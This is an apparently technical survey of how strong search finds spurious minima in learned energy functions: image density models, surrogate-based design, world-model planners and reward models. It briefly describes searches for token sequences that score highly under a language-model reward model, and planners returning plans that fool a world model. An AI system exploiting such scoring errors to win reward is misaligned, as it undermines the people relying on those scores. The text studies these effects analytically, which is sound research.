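# Spurious minima of learned energy functions: how strong minimization finds them and what prevents it

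## Learned energy functions and how they are minimized

An energy function assigns a number, E(x), to every candidate x, with lower numbers for candidates that are better or more likely. The name comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into states of low energy. A *learned energy function* is a neural network trained on data rather than a formula written by hand. A candidate can be an image, a protein sequence, the next word of a text or a list of commands for a robot arm. The network only scores candidates, and a separate *search* looks for one with low energy. The search can be any procedure for doing this, such as following gradients or trying many candidates and keeping the best.

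Ordinary prediction is an easy special case of energy minimization. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that a standard network f, which maps an input x to an output, amounts to the quadratic energy ‖y − f(x)‖²/2σ² over candidate outputs y. The only minimum of that energy is f(x), so a single pass through the network finds it. Most learned energies can't be minimized this way. They can have many minima, some of which may lie where nobody has checked the energy the network assigns.

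Every learned energy stands in for a true quantity, the *reference objective*, such as a value computed by a simulator or a laboratory measurement. The network is reliable only near its training data, which for images or molecules occupy a thin part of the space of candidates, called the *data manifold*. For example, a random grid of pixels is almost never a photograph.

### Three uses

The oldest of the three uses is as a density model, which estimates how likely each candidate is. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained networks on collections of small photographs to give low energy to images like those in the collection and high energy to everything else. To make a new image, their method starts from random noise and moves towards low energy. Training lowers the energy of real images and balances this by raising the energy of other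 points, called *negative samples*. *Contrastive divergence*, an older method, takes its negative samples from short sampling runs that start at data points. The reference objective is the true probability of an image under whatever process produced the collection. Nobody can compute that, so people judge such a model by its samples or by indirect scores.

To design something from existing measurements, an engineer can fit a network f to a table of past designs and their measured values, then look for the design with the highest f. This is equivalent to minimizing the energy E = −f. The network is called a *surrogate* because it stands in for the reference objective. If no new measurements are allowed during the search, the problem is *offline model-based optimization*. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*,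 describe the usual method, which is to fit f by least squares and then improve a design by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps in the direction in which f rises fastest. Their tasks include protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials. They propose a *conservative objective model* (COM), a surrogate whose training lowers its values at the points that gradient ascent on it reaches.

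In planning, the energy is a predicted distance to a goal. A *world model* is a network that predicts the states that follow from a sequence of actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies one to a robot arm, after training on about 62 hours of video of such arms at work. An encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into arrays of numbers, z and z_goal. For a candidate action sequence a, the world model predicts the array P(a) that the camera image would have after those actions, and the energy is

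E(a) = ‖P(a) − z_goal‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between prediction and goal. The robot carries out the first action of the lowest-energy sequence, takes a new picture and minimizes again. The reference objective is how close the arm really gets.

The network behind this last energy learned to predict video frames, not to assign energies. The energy is the distance from its prediction to the goal, so every prediction error is also an error in the energy. For one reaching task, *V-JEPA 2* plots the energy over two coordinates of a single movement and finds a fairly smooth surface with its minimum near the correct movement. This is encouraging, but a plan can combine many movements, and the plot covers very little of the space that a planner searches.

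### The Boltzmann distribution and temperature

An energy can also define probabilities. The *Boltzmann distribution* is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum (or integral) of exp(−E(x)/T) over all candidates, so that the probabilities add up to one. The *temperature* T sets how strongly sampling favours low energy. Z cancels when one compares two candidates, and only the energy difference remains: p(A)/p(B) = exp((E(B) − E(A))/T).

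In a system with two states, A with energy 1 and B with energy 2, A is e (about 2.7) times as likely as B at T = 1, which gives A a probability of 73%. At T = 10 the ratio falls to 1.1 and A's probability to 52.5%. At T = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000, so a sampler almost never returns B. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes minimization.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates the same range with a "Boltzmann optimizer" over four states, whose setting for optimizing power acts like 1/T. At power 0 the optimizer returns the distribution it started from. At power 1 the two better states gain probability and the worse ones lose it, and at power 10 only the best state still gains. The starting distribution in this picture is a *base distribution*, a distribution over plausible candidates (in practice usually learned from data) that a sampler reweights by energy:

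p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(−E(x)/T).

Without a base distribution, a very high temperature makes all candidates equally likely, nonsense included. With one, it gives back p₀.

A temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the energy. Multiplying E by ten and sampling at T = 1 gives the same distribution as sampling the original E at T = 0.1. Dai and Du note that when energies are summed, the weight on each term acts as an inverse temperature, and that separately trained energies have no common scale. So T = 1 is a natural choice for an energy that approximates a log-probability, as in the image models, but it is arbitrary for a surrogate in laboratory units or a distance between arrays of numbers.

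### Gradient descent, Langevin dynamics and the cross-entropy method

When the candidate is a list of continuous numbers, the gradient ∇E(x) gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and a search can step the other way. *Langevin dynamics*, the standard way to draw samples from a learned energy, takes the same step and adds random noise:

| Gradient descent | Langevin dynamics |
|---|---|
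| x ← x − η∇E(x) | x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2ηT) · ξ |

Here η is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard normal random numbers, drawn afresh at every step. The two rules differ only in the noise term, which vanishes at T = 0. The rule on the left moves downhill until it stops, while the rule on the right, with many small steps, produces samples from the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T.

Practitioners often choose the size of the noise separately from the step size. Du and Mordatch do so in their training algorithm, although the formula in their text ties the two together. If the noise has standard deviation s and the step size η is small, the effective temperature is s²/(2η), so halving the noise at a fixed step size cuts the temperature to a quarter. A procedure called sampling can therefore be very close to plain minimization, and anyone judging its output should calculate the effective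 temperature first.

Planners with world models more often use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which needs no gradients. It samples many candidates from a simple distribution, scores them, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to those and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines planners in which CEM draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 each time, so one plan takes 9,000 evaluations of the world model. The plan it returns is the mean of the final distribution, not the best sequence it sampled. Only the learned energy determines which candidates survive. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states that, in the planners it studies, CEM ranks candidates only by predicted distance to the goal.

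A planner can also use gradients. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), the planner starts from a random action sequence, uses the world model to predict where it leads, and adjusts all the actions at once by gradient descent on the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal.

### Spurious minima and local minima

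A *spurious minimum* is a point or region to which the learned energy assigns a low value but the reference objective does not. Planning gives the clearest cases, because a simulator can carry out the plan. Tian and colleagues call a plan genuine if carrying it out leads to the goal, and adversarial if it reaches the goal only in the world model's prediction. In one of their examples, the task is to move through a door into another room. The plan is predicted to end at the goal, but in the simulator it ends on the wrong side of the wall. They compute the true cost by applying the planner's distance formula to the frame the simulator reaches instead of the predicted one, so any difference between the two costs can only come from the prediction.

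Agrawal and colleagues measure this difference as the model-simulator gap, which is the true distance to the goal minus the predicted distance. A large positive gap means that the plan is worse than its energy suggests, but it produces a spurious minimum only when it makes a bad plan look like one of the best. If the predicted distance is 50 and the true distance is 80, the energy is badly wrong, but a sensible search would reject the plan anyway. A negative gap hides a good plan, which is less harmful because nobody mistakes the result for a success.

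Different fields use different terms for something close to a spurious minimum as defined here. Trabucco and colleagues describe designs that "fool" the model. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe "spurious optimizations" with misleadingly high estimates outside the training distribution. Du and Mordatch use the term "spurious modes".

Optimization theory uses the word "spurious" differently. *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020) defines a spurious local minimum as a local minimum that is not global. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) uses the term in the same way for neural network training, where the search is over the network's weights. This definition compares different points of one function, whereas the definition for learned energies compares the energy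 with the reference objective at the same point. The global minimum of a learned energy can therefore be spurious, and a local minimum that is not global may not be.

An invented example with three candidates, each a local minimum of the energy, makes the difference concrete:

| Candidate | Learned energy | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 |

A search that stops at A is trapped. Its final energy of 3 correctly shows that it failed to find low energy, and restarting from somewhere else might well lead to B. If the search stops at C instead, it has found the lowest energy there is, as it was built to do, but C is the worst of the three candidates.

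Much of the literature on hard searches is about candidates like A. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that the planning cost can have many local minima, and it learns representations in which distance to the goal is a better guide. *Learning Energy-based Spatial-Temporal Generative ConvNets for Dynamic Patterns* (2019) says that the noise in Langevin dynamics keeps gradient descent from getting trapped in local minima. A stronger search is a sensible way to avoid getting trapped at A, but it does not solve the problem of C, because a search that escapes from A more reliably may also reach C more reliably.

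The two problems can occur together. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why gradient-based planning has performed poorly: the search may drive the world model into states unlike its training data, and the energy surface may have many poor local minima and flat regions. They also suspect that the gap is large at some of those local minima. The energy at such a point is lower than it should be, even though it is not the lowest on the surface. A high final energy suggests that the search was trapped or that the problem has no good candidate. A low final energy is equally consistent with B and C, and only the reference objective can distinguish them.

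### Minimization at every use

In the design problem, someone minimizes a learned energy once and then builds the result. Newer systems minimize repeatedly as they run. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) presents networks that assign an energy to a context together with a candidate continuation. To make a prediction, the network starts from random numbers and takes gradient steps that lower the energy. It can also run several such descents and keep the result with the lowest energy, which adds a second search. When such a network writes text, it runs a minimization for every word. The world-model planner of *V-JEPA 2* also runs a new minimization before each movement of the robot arm.

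Frequent minimization is not always harmful. Gladstone and colleagues report that additional computation of this kind improved their language models' predictions by as much as 29%, so in those tests lower energy usually meant a better answer. However, the models were small and had been trained through the same kind of descent. Dai and Du caution that a related method, which also trains an energy function through a fixed number of descent steps, does not by itself guarantee that longer optimization will improve predictions.

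Another proposal is to use the same scores to find options that are good enough, then pick one of them at random instead of taking the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this method, called quantilization, using the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a picker that optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing from only bad apples. The argument depends on the heap being mostly good, and *Embedded Agency* treats it as an open question where such a trusted distribution would come from.

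## Why training leaves low energy where there are no data

A training loss depends on the energy at particular points. Training sets the energy at those points and, because networks vary fairly smoothly, near them too. Everywhere else, the energy is whatever the architecture, initial weights and optimizer happen to produce. Common training methods use different points, so they leave the energy unconstrained in different regions.

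### Regression

Engineers fit surrogates and most world models by regression, which adds up the prediction errors at the recorded examples. An example with two variables shows how much this leaves undetermined. Let the true energy be

E*(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + 10x₂²,

which has its minimum, zero, at (1, 0). Suppose that every measured candidate lies on the line x₂ = 0, so this line is the data manifold. The model is

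E(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + a·x₂ + b·x₂²,

with a and b to be learned. On the line both extra terms vanish, so the model fits every measurement perfectly for every a and b. Training doesn't change them either. The derivative of the model's output with respect to a is x₂, and with respect to b it is x₂². Both are zero at every data point, so a and b keep their initial values.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0. The predicted energy then falls everywhere as x₂ decreases, so gradient descent keeps lowering x₂. At (1, −4) the predicted energy is −2, lower than any energy in the data, while the true energy is 160. The search continues past this point because the predicted energy has no minimum, and the final x₂ depends only on the step size and the number of steps.

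A positive b gives the model a minimum, at x₂ = −a/2b. With a = 0.5 the results are as follows:

| b | x₂ at the minimum | Predicted energy | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −25 | −6.25 | 6,250 |
| 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.625 | 62.5 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 10 | −0.025 | −0.00625 | 0.00625 |

All four models fit the data perfectly and have the same wrong slope there. The slope does almost no harm when the energy rises steeply enough on either side of the line. A conservative penalty creates this rise by raising the energy at the points that descent reaches. Weight decay, the usual way to keep a network's weights small, would not be enough here, because it would bring a and b to zero, and (1, −4) would then tie with the true optimum.

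Real measurements never lie exactly on a line, but their scatter helps only if it is large enough to change the energy by more than the measurement error. Suppose x₂ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, each measurement of the energy has an error with standard deviation 0.1, and there are 400 measurements. A least-squares fit then estimates a with a standard error of 0.5, so the slope in the example would be an ordinary result. The standard error of b is about 29, against a true value of 10, so the data can't reliably determine whether the energy rises or falls with distance from the line.

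The input space of a network trained on common image collections has thousands of directions like x₂. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) surveys estimates of how many independent directions of variation these collections have, and all the estimates are orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values.

The same problem affects planners. A world model learns only from recorded actions, so its prediction for an action sequence unlike any in the recordings can be wrong in any way, including by predicting that the sequence reaches the goal when it doesn't.

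### The likelihood gradient

Density models have a defence that regression lacks. Their probabilities must add up to one, so low energy in one place takes probability away from everywhere else. At temperature 1 the log-probability of a data point x is

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x′)) dx′.

Training changes the network's weights θ to raise this quantity. The derivative of the first term is straightforward. For the second,

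∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇θE(x′) · exp(−E(x′)) dx′ = −𝔼[∇θE(x′)],

where the expectation 𝔼 is over candidates x′ drawn from the model's own distribution, because exp(−E(x′))/Z is exactly the probability density of x′. Putting the two together gives

∇θ log p(x) = −∇θE(x) + 𝔼[∇θE(x′)].

A step in this direction lowers the energy at the data point and raises it at negative samples drawn from the model itself. It doesn't require computing Z, because a single sample from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, as *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains.

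In the two-variable example, this corrects the slope. The derivative of E with respect to a is x₂, which is zero at the data, so the gradient for a is the average x₂ of the model's samples. With a = 0.5, the samples drift towards negative x₂, so their average is negative and training reduces a.

Training can also raise the energy of a separate low region far from the data. Subtracting h·B(x) from the energy makes a hole of depth h, where B is a bump centred on x₂ = −20 and zero elsewhere. The gradient for h is minus the average of B over the model's samples, so training makes the hole shallower at a rate roughly proportional to the probability that a model sample falls in it.

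This protection depends on a region's probability, whereas a search for the lowest energy depends on its depth, and in many dimensions a deep region can have very little probability. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a hole is half as wide in every direction as the region holding the data, and its energy is lower by 100, the lower energy multiplies the hole's probability by e¹⁰⁰, but the smaller volume divides it by 2³⁰⁷², which is about e²¹²⁹. Even perfect sampling would never produce a negative sample there, yet a minimizer that got into the hole would find a far lower energy than that of any real photograph.

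Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that an unrestricted network would maximize the exact likelihood of a finite data set by putting all its probability on the training examples. Any sensible energy between and beyond those examples must therefore come from the architecture, the network's limited capacity and the way it is trained.

### Short chains and what long chains find

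Drawing a true sample from the model takes a very long run of Langevin dynamics, and training needs fresh samples at every update. Contrastive divergence saves time by running short chains from data points, but these don't go far. If the energy is flat, 100 steps with a step size of 0.005 and a temperature of 1 give each coordinate's displacement a standard deviation of 1. A low-energy region 20 units away is then 20 standard deviations away, so chains almost never reach it unless the energy slopes down towards it from the data.

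B is zero at every data point and every negative sample, so the estimated gradient for h is also zero and the hole keeps whatever depth it had. In a real network no single weight controls the hole. Updates from other points also change the energy there, and could deepen the hole as easily as fill it. Short chains correct a wrong slope at the data, since even a few steps downhill change the average x₂, but they don't correct the energy far from the data.

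The clearest evidence that this happens in practice came from Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. They studied convolutional networks trained on images and ran the chains much longer than anyone had during training. Earlier models had produced realistic pictures with short chains, but in every earlier implementation the long chains ended in oversaturated images with much lower energy than the real photographs. The paper's examples included long-run samples from one of Du and Mordatch's models.

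In their explanation, training adjusts the steepness of the energy until chains reach realistic images after the number of steps used in training, but the loss doesn't require the chains to stay there. If training uses 100 steps, a chain produces a good image at step 100 and moves to lower energy if it keeps running. Samples from short chains therefore don't reveal the low-energy regions away from the data.

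The usual training curve doesn't reveal low energy away from the data either. It plots the average energy of the data minus the average energy of the negative samples, which would be zero for a perfect model with perfect sampling. Nijkamp and colleagues found that this difference gets close to zero after only a few updates, whether or not the sampling chains are close to the model's true distribution.

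They also trained networks that largely avoided the defect. In one comparison on photographs of flowers, the faulty network used 100 steps from random noise for each update. The better one used 500 steps and continued the chains from one update to the next. The size of the noise also mattered. If the gradients are much larger than the noise, a chain behaves like plain gradient descent, and the network learns only the path along which chains travel. With the noise properly tuned, long chains that started at photographs continued to produce realistic images. This is good evidence about the energy near the data, but weaker evidence about the rest of the space. The researchers acknowledge that their chains have difficulty moving between separate low regions, so a chain that starts at a photograph could miss a spurious minimum elsewhere however long it runs.

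These results are from 2019, so their claim about all earlier models covers only the methods of that time. Later work has treated the defect as established and has mostly tried to work around it. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) cites it as a reason to train without chains, using negative samples made by adding random noise to the data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe two workarounds for sampling from a finished model. One starts new chains from samples stored during training, and the other samples from a mixture of saved versions of the network. These methods can give better pictures, but they don't remove low energy from places that the stored chains never reached. Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, which avoid the long chains by learning slopes instead of energies.

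### Score matching

Learning slopes goes back to *score matching*, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. The score is −∇E(x), the downhill direction. It doesn't involve Z, so no sampling is necessary. Ideally, training would minimize the squared difference between the model's slopes and the true ones at the data points. The true slopes are unknown, but Hyvärinen showed that, under mild conditions, one can minimize the average over the data of

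½‖∇E(x)‖² − ΔE(x)

instead, where ΔE is the sum of the second derivatives of E. The first term is small when the energy is flat at the data. The second rewards energy that curves upwards there, so that each data point tends to sit at the bottom of a bowl.

The loss for the coordinate x₂ of the two-variable example is ½a² − 2b when all the data lie on the line. Training brings a to zero, which removes the wrong slope that regression could not remove, but it also increases b without limit.

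Score matching compares slopes only where there are data, so it can fail to learn which of two separated minima is deeper. For example, suppose the data form two clusters on a line, each a bell curve of width 1, centred at −5 and 5, with 90% of the data in the left cluster and 10% in the right. The left minimum of the true energy is deeper by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the proportions are swapped, the right minimum is deeper by the same amount, but the slope at the centre of the left cluster changes by less than 10⁻¹⁹. The two energies have practically the same loss, although a search for the lowest energy would end in a different cluster for each. *Energy Discrepancies* calls this problem nearsightedness and attributes it to the wide stretches of low probability between clusters. Training would need the slopes along a path between the clusters to learn the relative depths, and hardly any data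 lie there.

The same reasoning applies to a third minimum with no data in it. Its depth doesn't affect the loss, because score matching never evaluates the energy there. An exactly computed likelihood would depend on the minimum's probability.

The standard remedy is to add random noise to the data and learn the slopes of the blurred distribution. A little noise keeps the blurred distribution close to the real one but leaves the gaps between clusters almost empty. Enough noise to fill the gaps also blurs the detail. Diffusion models therefore learn the slopes at many noise levels, from nearly clean data to pure noise. At high noise the clusters overlap, so their proportions do affect the slopes. To generate an image, the sampler starts at high noise and works down.

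Minimizing only the lowest-noise energy of a diffusion model gives up this advantage, because almost all the training examples for that energy lay very close to the data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that sampling through all the noise levels works much better than using the lowest alone. A more basic obstacle is that, as Pham notes, the network in a diffusion model outputs slopes directly, and these need not be the gradient of any energy function. In that case there may be no single number per candidate to minimize.

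*Energy Discrepancies* instead sums the score-matching losses over a continuous range of noise levels. The sum reduces to a difference between two energies, one at the data and one at noisy copies of the data. As the range widens, the loss approaches the likelihood. The method largely corrects the nearsightedness in low-dimensional tests, including one that estimates the proportions of two clusters, but it had a different problem on images.

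### Manifold overfitting and canyons

Likelihood training has trouble with thin data even when its sampling is perfect. Suppose again that the data lie exactly on x₂ = 0, and let the energy be g(x₁) + b·x₂², where g is any function that describes how likely the different positions along the line are. The log-probability of a data point is then

log p(x) = −g(x₁) − log Z₁ + ½ log(b/π),

where Z₁ is the integral of exp(−g). Increasing b squeezes the probability onto the line and raises the last term without limit, and it does so whatever g is. A model with a completely wrong g can reach any likelihood one cares to name.

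Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this *manifold overfitting*. The general theorem, from earlier work by some of the same authors, covers any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For any distribution on the manifold, even a wrong one, there is a sequence of models whose likelihood grows without limit while their samples approach that distribution. In the example, improving g still raises the likelihood at any fixed b, but only by a limited amount, while increasing b raises it without limit. Increasing b from 100 to 10,000 adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood for each missing dimension, or about 6,900 over 3,000 missing dimensions, which can easily outweigh the effect of differences in g.

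As a result, the depth of the energy along the data manifold may be nearly arbitrary, so the lowest-energy point a search finds among plausible candidates need not be the most likely one. Low energy can also extend beyond the manifold. If the data lie on a line in three-dimensional space, the likelihood again grows without limit as a model concentrates its probability on a plane that contains the line. The rest of the plane then has low energy although it holds no data. Held-out data don't reveal either fault, because they lie on the same manifold as the training data. The survey therefore recommends judging models by their samples rather than by test likelihood.

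Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that a penalty on steepness cannot completely prevent this. Any sequence of models that approaches a distribution on a thin manifold must have a density that grows without limit near the manifold and gets arbitrarily close to zero away from it. A penalty that prevented this behavior would also stop the model from learning the distribution. Adding a small amount of noise to the data keeps the density finite but leaves a very sharp peak, and experiments have shown that noise alone isn't enough.

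The result is an energy shaped like a canyon, with a low floor along the data and very steep walls. *Energy Discrepancies*, which credits Yann LeCun with the warning about canyons, reports that applying its loss directly to images produced one. The energy was no use for generating images because it did not represent the distribution between data points. This was partly due to the negative samples, which were made by adding random noise to images. Such noise almost always moves an image straight off the data manifold, so the network learned that energy should rise away from the manifold but very little about how it should vary along it. The noisy copies also all lie at nearly the same distance from the original image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 numbers moves an image by about 5.5 almost every time. Training on these copies raises the energy at that distance but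 leaves it unconstrained much farther away.

In a canyon the energy rises steeply away from the data, whereas in the regression example it didn't rise. The steep walls are correct for a density model, since images just off the manifold are improbable. The correct value of b for the cost in the example is 10, but for the density, with a scatter of 0.01 around the line, it is 5,000. A density energy can therefore keep a search near the data but isn't a substitute for the cost.

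*Energy Discrepancies* avoids the canyon by compressing each image to a short list of numbers and learning the energy over those lists, where the data are no longer thin. Another option is an energy that can't go below zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues discuss one that equals the error an autoencoder makes when it compresses and restores an image. They hypothesize that the lower limit helps to avoid manifold overfitting, but probably lowers image quality. The limit would also reduce the damage from a search, because if real images have an error close to zero, a bad image can match their energy but can't go much below it.

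### New minima as a sign of generalization

Pham's results are evidence that not every minimum away from the training data is a fault. The thesis examines how the energy of a diffusion model changes as the training set grows. For each of four image collections, Pham trained models on 38 training sets, from two images up to the whole collection, and generated four times as many images as each model had been trained on. Some generated images were near-copies of training images. Others appeared repeatedly but matched no training image, which suggests that the model had formed minima away from the training data. The rest were all different from one another.

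As the amount of training data increased, the models went from producing mostly copies of training images to producing mostly new images that did not repeat. Repeated images that matched no training example appeared mainly in between, just as the models began to generalize. Their basins, the regions from which the sampler returns to the same image, were larger than those of the non-repeating images.

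Pham also trained models on points from a circle, where one can plot the energy. With two training points, the minima were at those points. With nine, the model had formed new minima, with lower energy than the nearby training points. With a thousand, the energy was low all the way around the circle, as it should be. Pham claims that the new minima appear when generalization begins, but not that they cause it.

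The thesis calls these intermediate images "spurious", a term from work on Hopfield networks, an early type of memory network, where researchers regarded such states as defects. In the thesis, the term means only that the minimum is not a training example. Its low energy may or may not be warranted, as a small calculation shows. At noise level s, a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly has an energy equal (up to scale and a constant) to minus the logarithm of a sum of bell curves of width s, one around each training point. If there are only two training points and they are less than 2s apart, the bell curves merge and the energy has a single minimum halfway between the points.

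If the two points are 10 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, the minimum halfway between them is within 0.004 of the circle and is a good new candidate. If they are on opposite sides and s is above 1, the minimum is at the centre, as far from the circle as a point inside it can be. The same smoothing produces both minima, and neither is in the training set, but only the one at the centre is a bad candidate and therefore spurious in the sense that matters to a search.

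One of Pham's image models, trained on pictures of clothing, repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve. The training set had many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. If the reference objective is the probability of finding such a picture in the collection, the low energy the model assigned to the one-sleeved shirt is probably a mistake. It may not be a mistake for someone looking for new shirt designs, who could only tell by judging the shirt itself.

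## How a search turns model error into a spurious minimum

A model's errors can determine where a search ends even if they average to zero. The search keeps candidates with low predicted energy, and a candidate can have low predicted energy because its true energy is low or because the model underestimates it. The more candidates the search tries, the larger the underestimates it can find.

### The optimizer's curse

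Suppose N candidates all have the same true energy, and the model's predicted energies have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. The candidate with the lowest predicted energy is the one with the most negative error. On average, its predicted energy is too low by 0.85s if N = 3, by 2.5s if N = 100 and by 4.9s if N = 1,000,000.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The errors don't have to be normal or independent. Let A be the candidate with the lowest true energy and B the one the search picks. B's predicted energy is at most A's, because the search picks the lowest predicted energy. If A's error averages zero, A's predicted energy is on average equal to its true energy, which is at most B's true energy. So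 B's predicted energy is on average no higher than its true energy, and it is strictly lower if errors sometimes make the search pick a worse candidate.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives figures for three options. If neighbouring true values differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (the original article had 0.22), and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. If they differ by three standard deviations, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. A search over thousands of similar candidates is closer to the case where all the true values are equal.

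Drawing N candidates at random from a base distribution and keeping the best one is a fairly weak way to find errors. For large N, the winner's expected error grows roughly as s·√(2 ln N), so going from a hundred candidates to a million less than doubles it. There are also fewer than N independent errors, because a smooth network makes similar errors on similar candidates.

### Selection when true values differ

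Selection also finds good candidates if there are any. Call a candidate's *gain* the amount by which its energy is below the average. Let true gains be normally distributed with variance v, and let the errors be independent of them with variance s². For any candidate, the expected true gain is then

v/(v + s²) × predicted gain.

The table shows a poor model with v = 1 and s = 2, so the errors are twice as large as the true differences.

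| Candidates tried | Predicted gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Four fifths of the predicted gain is error at every N, and the disappointment grows from 4.5 to 8.7 as N increases. But the true gain grows too, so more search is still worthwhile. The optimizer's curse alone explains why results are worse than predicted, but not why they would get worse as the search continues.

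*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the usual remedy, which is to start with a prior distribution over the true values and treat each prediction as noisy evidence. Here this means multiplying every predicted gain by 0.2, which corrects the expectation but doesn't change which candidate ranks first. The ranking can change if the model is less accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose again that v = 1. A candidate near the data has a predicted gain of 2 with s = 0.5, and one far from the data has a predicted gain of 4 with s = 3. The corrected gains are 1.6 and 0.4, so the order reverses. But this correction requires knowing s far from the data, where there are no measurements to estimate it from.

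### When more search makes the result worse

The true value of the winner can fall if the model's errors are larger among bad candidates. Suppose a search draws equal numbers of candidates from near the data and from far away. Near the data, the model is exact, and true gains have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Far from the data, every candidate has a true gain of −5, and the model's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

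| Candidates in each group | Best predicted gain, near | Best predicted gain, far | Typical true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 or −5, about equally often |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6.6 | −5 |

The model is unbiased in both groups, and its average prediction is correctly much worse for the far group. A small search usually returns a good candidate, but a large one almost always returns a bad one.

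Rare but very large errors can also cause a decline, even if they are unrelated to a candidate's true gain. Suppose the model is exact except for one candidate in 10,000, chosen at random, whose predicted gain is too high by anything between 0 and 1,000. True gains again have standard deviation 1. The expected true gain of the selected candidate rises from 2.5 with 100 candidates to 2.9 with 1,000. It then falls to 1.4 with 10,000 and to almost zero with 100,000, because a search that large almost certainly includes a candidate with a huge error.

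*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast for candidates scored by their true value plus an independent error. A heavy tail is one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit. This is because an extremely high score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true value when errors are heavy-tailed, whereas with light tails both parts have to contribute.

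Whether errors are normal or have thicker tails makes a very large practical difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between the measure and the goal among only the top-scoring candidates. Suppose the correlation over all candidates is 0.99. For normal errors, their formula implies that the correlation among the selected candidates stays clearly positive until the search keeps fewer than about one in 50 billion. For errors with thicker tails, their rule of thumb is to keep at least the top 14%. If the search keeps fewer, higher predictions can go with lower true values.

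If a model's errors are independent of the true values, a long search may do no better on average than a random pick, but it won't do worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where it does worse because the errors depend on the true value. The errors have mean zero and the same variance for every true value, but their tails are thickest for the worst candidates. As the search gets longer, the expected true value of the candidate it selects falls without limit.

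*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows with another example that the error's dependence on the true value can matter more than the weight of its tail. The true value G is at least zero and averages 1, and the error is usually large only when G is small. Given G, the probability of an error above x is exp(−G(x − 1)) for x above 1. Among candidates with an error of x, the average of G is 2/x, or 0.02 for an error of 100. Replacing x by x² in the exponent gives each candidate's error a lighter tail, but the average of G then falls faster, as 2/x². A lighter tail makes large errors rarer, but it can also confine them more strictly to the worst candidates.

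There is limited direct evidence about the tails of real models' error distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, networks that score a language model's answers (a high reward corresponds to a low energy). The rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normally distributed. A 1,000-iteration search for high-scoring token sequences reached a reward of only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. These results are evidence against very large errors in that reward model, but 16,000 samples are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a million texts. Kwa and colleagues also say that the independence their theorems require seems not to hold in practice.

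The data-free regions described in the previous section are a more obvious source of trouble. Most candidates there are bad and the model's errors can be any size, and these two properties together produce a decline.

### Following the gradient

A gradient search doesn't rely on chance to find model error, because the gradient combines many small errors into one direction. Suppose 10,000 directions have no effect on the true energy, but the learned energy has a slope of 0.01 in each of them. This error would be very hard to detect in the data, since 400 measurements left a standard error of 0.5 on a slope of this kind in the previous section's regression example.

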